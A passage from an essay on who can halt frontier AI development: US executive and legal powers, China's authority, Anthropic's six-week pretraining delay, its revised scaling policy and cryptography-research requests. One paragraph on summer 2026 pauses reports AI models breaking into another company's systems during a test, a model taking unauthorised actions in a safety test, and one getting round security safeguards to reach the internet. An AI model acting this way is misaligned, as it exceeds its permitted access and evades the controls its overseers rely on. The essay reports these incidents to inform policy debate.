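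The letter is good evidence that one official can quickly stop people from using an AI model. Anthropic disputed the reason for the order but obeyed it, and without it, the models would almost certainly have stayed available. Compliance was easy to check because customers would have noticed if the models still worked. Lutnick signed the letter, but that doesn't show whether the president ordered it or merely let it happen. The halt was short and went further than the order required, since Americans lost access too.

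The letter did not stop Anthropic from developing new models. Keeping foreign employees away from Mythos 5 for two weeks may have disrupted some research, but the company's American staff could continue training any models they chose.

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop a model, but it asked for a transparent process set out in statute. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government should be able to block the release or training of models that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he asked for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but he thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is immature. A formal process would make a halt slower to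 order, but the halt would probably survive a lawsuit more easily than one based on a private letter.

### Could a president stop a training run?

Nixon could end the biological weapons programme because his own government ran it. To stop an AI developer, a president would have to give orders to a private company, which generally requires authority from Congress.

President Truman could order work on the hydrogen bomb, but he had no authority to take over the country's steel mills. In 1952, during the Korean War, he ordered his commerce secretary to seize them to prevent a strike. Less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has become the standard guide to such disputes. Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action,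 uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president defies Congress.

Congress has not passed a law that clearly lets the president halt AI training, so a president who wanted to halt it would have to stretch a law that Congress wrote for something else.

| Power | What it allows | Could it stop training? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Requiring licences to send technology abroad or share it with foreigners in the United States | It could keep foreign staff off a project, but Americans could carry on |
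| Defense Production Act, 1950 | Giving defence orders priority, allocating scarce materials and facilities, and demanding information | It could require reports, as Biden's 2023 order did; withholding chips from a training run would be a new use |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, 1977 | Blocking transactions with a foreign interest during an emergency that comes largely from abroad | It might reach foreign investors and customers, but hardly an American company using its own chips |
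| Government purchasing | Refusing to buy from a company | No, though losing the business could put pressure on the company |

Export controls probably come closest to a power to order AI developers to stop. Mayer Brown warns that on a broad reading of the June letter, a company might need licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain its AI systems. American AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so this could slow their work considerably. But a court might well object if the government used an export law to stop domestic research.

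Companies could also argue that a ban on research violates freedom of speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls on encryption software, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges agreed that source code was protected speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could rule again. So it is unclear how far the argument would protect a training run, which is much less like publishing than sharing source code is.

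Even an order that would lose in court could stop work for a while. The steel companies needed almost two months to defeat Truman, and the June restrictions lasted less than three weeks. Moe and Howell describe this advantage of moving first. A president could perhaps impose a pause of a few weeks on doubtful legal grounds, but a company would have time and a strong reason to challenge one that lasted years.

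Amodei's proposal for legislation also suggests that existing powers are inadequate. He had already written in a June essay that transparency laws and export controls on chips were "not enough". Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, that he wants the law to allow "blocking the training or deployment of models" that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. If Congress passed such a law, a regulator could stop training without the president having to improvise, but Congress would have made the first decision to allow a halt.

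### What could China's leaders order?

China's leaders face far fewer legal obstacles, and have twice taken actions that an American president could not have taken by decree. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's public share offering, which would have been the world's largest, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised the regulators. In July 2021, the government banned for-profit tutoring of children in core school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry.

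Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content and security, but those rules exempt research and development that does not serve the public. Like Lutnick's letter, these formal rules control access to AI more than its development. China's leadership could still stop a training run through regulators, party committees inside companies or state-owned suppliers of computing power.

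Whether everyone would obey is harder to say. Some tutors kept teaching secretly after the 2021 ban, and local officials often have reason to protect companies that bring jobs and taxes. As with an international halt, a ban on very large training runs would probably be easier to enforce than a ban on research into better algorithms. Chinese companies have also published the weights of many models, and Beijing cannot recall copies that people abroad have already downloaded.

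China's leadership could also use its authority to advance a technology rather than restrain it. Soviet leaders used similar power to expand their biological weapons programme, and China's government has made AI a national priority. Xi Jinping could probably stop China's leading developers more quickly than an American president could stop American ones, but only if he decided that the danger outweighed the benefits of continuing.

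### Anthropic delays a training run

AI companies had already paused some training in the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed the training of its most powerful models in September after one got round security safeguards and reached the internet.

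More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, also signed an open letter that summer asking the American government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) argued that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it follows human intentions and values. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. The forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining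 Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in full.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if its progress by January is unsatisfactory. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These transfers may matter more than the delay if they continue after January.

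It is not clear who made the decision, because Amodei wrote only that "we" had made it. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the company's regular risk reports and make the final decision on any resulting development plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. The two of them could therefore probably have ordered the delay without a vote.

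Anthropic needs extra approval to go ahead with a dangerous model only when its case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the same risk anyway. The board and the trust must then both approve the risk report. This resembles the arrangement that did best in the earlier numerical example, in which one person could stop the work but several had to agree to restart it.

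It is also unclear whether anyone had to be overruled. Staff on the pretraining team may have objected, but investors apparently didn't mind. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading 11 days earlier, rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. But shareholders' reaction to a six-week delay is little guide to how they would react to a two-year halt.

### What six weeks can buy

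Amodei called the six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports that in his group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of its length, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both assessments can be right. Six weeks is a significant part of a lead of a few months, so the delay could do Anthropic considerable commercial harm. But the company continued its other research, and better methods discovered during the delay would help it catch up later, so dangerous capabilities could be postponed by much less than six weeks.

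Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. This smaller restriction might have a larger effect than the pretraining delay, which affects only one model, if Anthropic repeats it for each new model. Lifland's group estimates that keeping to this throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants legislation to require 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the same milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

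Some people doubted that the delay was restraint. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have recently finished pretraining other models and be moving its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. The staff transfers also count against this suspicion, but an outsider would need to see the company's original training schedule to settle it. Reagan raised the same doubt about Gorbachev's moratorium.

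Other critics accept that the delay was real but object to leaving such decisions to companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune after the summer pauses that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not only ad hoc decisions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's strategy of trying to stay near the front so that others will copy its safety practices also encourages them to race towards superintelligence. He considers even the best of those practices badly inadequate.

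In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

A chief executive with the authority to stop might not use it alone, for a reason that a commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated with rough numbers. Suppose Anthropic thinks the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent if it gets to advanced AI first and 60 per cent if a rival does. By that estimate, dropping out would make the world less safe, even though a 20 per cent chance of disaster is terrible. But a rival that considers itself the most careful developer could reach the same conclusion, and then nobody would drop out. The comparison also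 leaves out a joint pause, so it doesn't show that pausing together would be worse than racing.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, nine months before the delay, Anthropic replaced a stronger commitment with a more flexible policy. Under the earlier policy, it would stop training a model that reached certain capability thresholds unless the company could be sure the model was safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

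Anthropic's policy gives a fuller version of the argument. If one developer stopped and others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic now promises to delay development only in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which means roughly one that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

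- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise ends if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will delay as needed until it at least matches their precautions.

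The first promise is what Carlsmith calls burning a lead. Neither promise covers a close race against careless competitors, where a pause would have the greatest drawbacks and perhaps be most needed. In the policy, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but doesn't commit to it.

Defenders of the change can point out that the old pledge was never fully binding. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post that gives its author's personal views, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Under the current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The same few people who promise that a company will stop can usually withdraw that promise, and only a law or a contract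 that outsiders can enforce would prevent them from doing so.

The delay in November shows that Anthropic could still act alone without a binding promise. It also shows that a short delay is much easier to accept than an open-ended obligation. Anthropic chose when the delay would start and what standard would end it, and it could cut the delay short if a competitor moved ahead. The old pledge could have required Anthropic to stop when stopping would hurt its business most.

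### Requests and voluntary promises

The government can also ask companies to hold back without ordering them to. According to Mayer Brown, another AI developer announced on 26 June 2026, the day Lutnick loosened the restrictions on Mythos 5, that it would first release its new models only to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The company described this as a short-term step. It had just seen the government force a competitor to withdraw its models, so it probably took the request more seriously than it would have a month earlier.

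The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is a voluntary agreement. Amodei writes that it advocates steps across the industry similar to Anthropic's use of "embedded evaluators", independent experts with roughly the same access as a company's employees. Anthropic had committed to this earlier that month, so its decision can't be credited to the accord. The accord may have had more influence on less willing companies, but they can stop following it without breaking the law.

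The accord could still make a future halt more reliable. Nixon had no independent way to find out that CIA officers had kept a toxin he had renounced. Evaluators inside an AI company might notice if staff continued a training run after the chief executive or the government had ordered it stopped, but they would need permission to report it to someone outside the company.

The American government's reported request about cryptography is harder to assess. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence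 officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies paused.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which they plan to adopt in their own systems by the middle of 2027. They didn't announce a pause, and they defended testing their models' abilities in cryptography, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

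The companies did accept some limits. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they restricted access to the research, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods. These limits apply more to sharing knowledge than to producing it. The companies might have adopted them without any request, since publishing a way to attack the internet's encryption would have endangered their own systems and customers.

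On 8 December, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It is therefore uncertain whether anyone in government asked for a halt, who made the decision, and whether any company stopped work it would otherwise have continued.

VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, a practice he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the June letter may be only the most visible of several interventions. Customers noticed when Anthropic switched off two models they were using, and one customer sued, but nobody outside the company and the government is likely to notice if a model is never released. A mistaken or politically motivated decision to block one could therefore go unchallenged.
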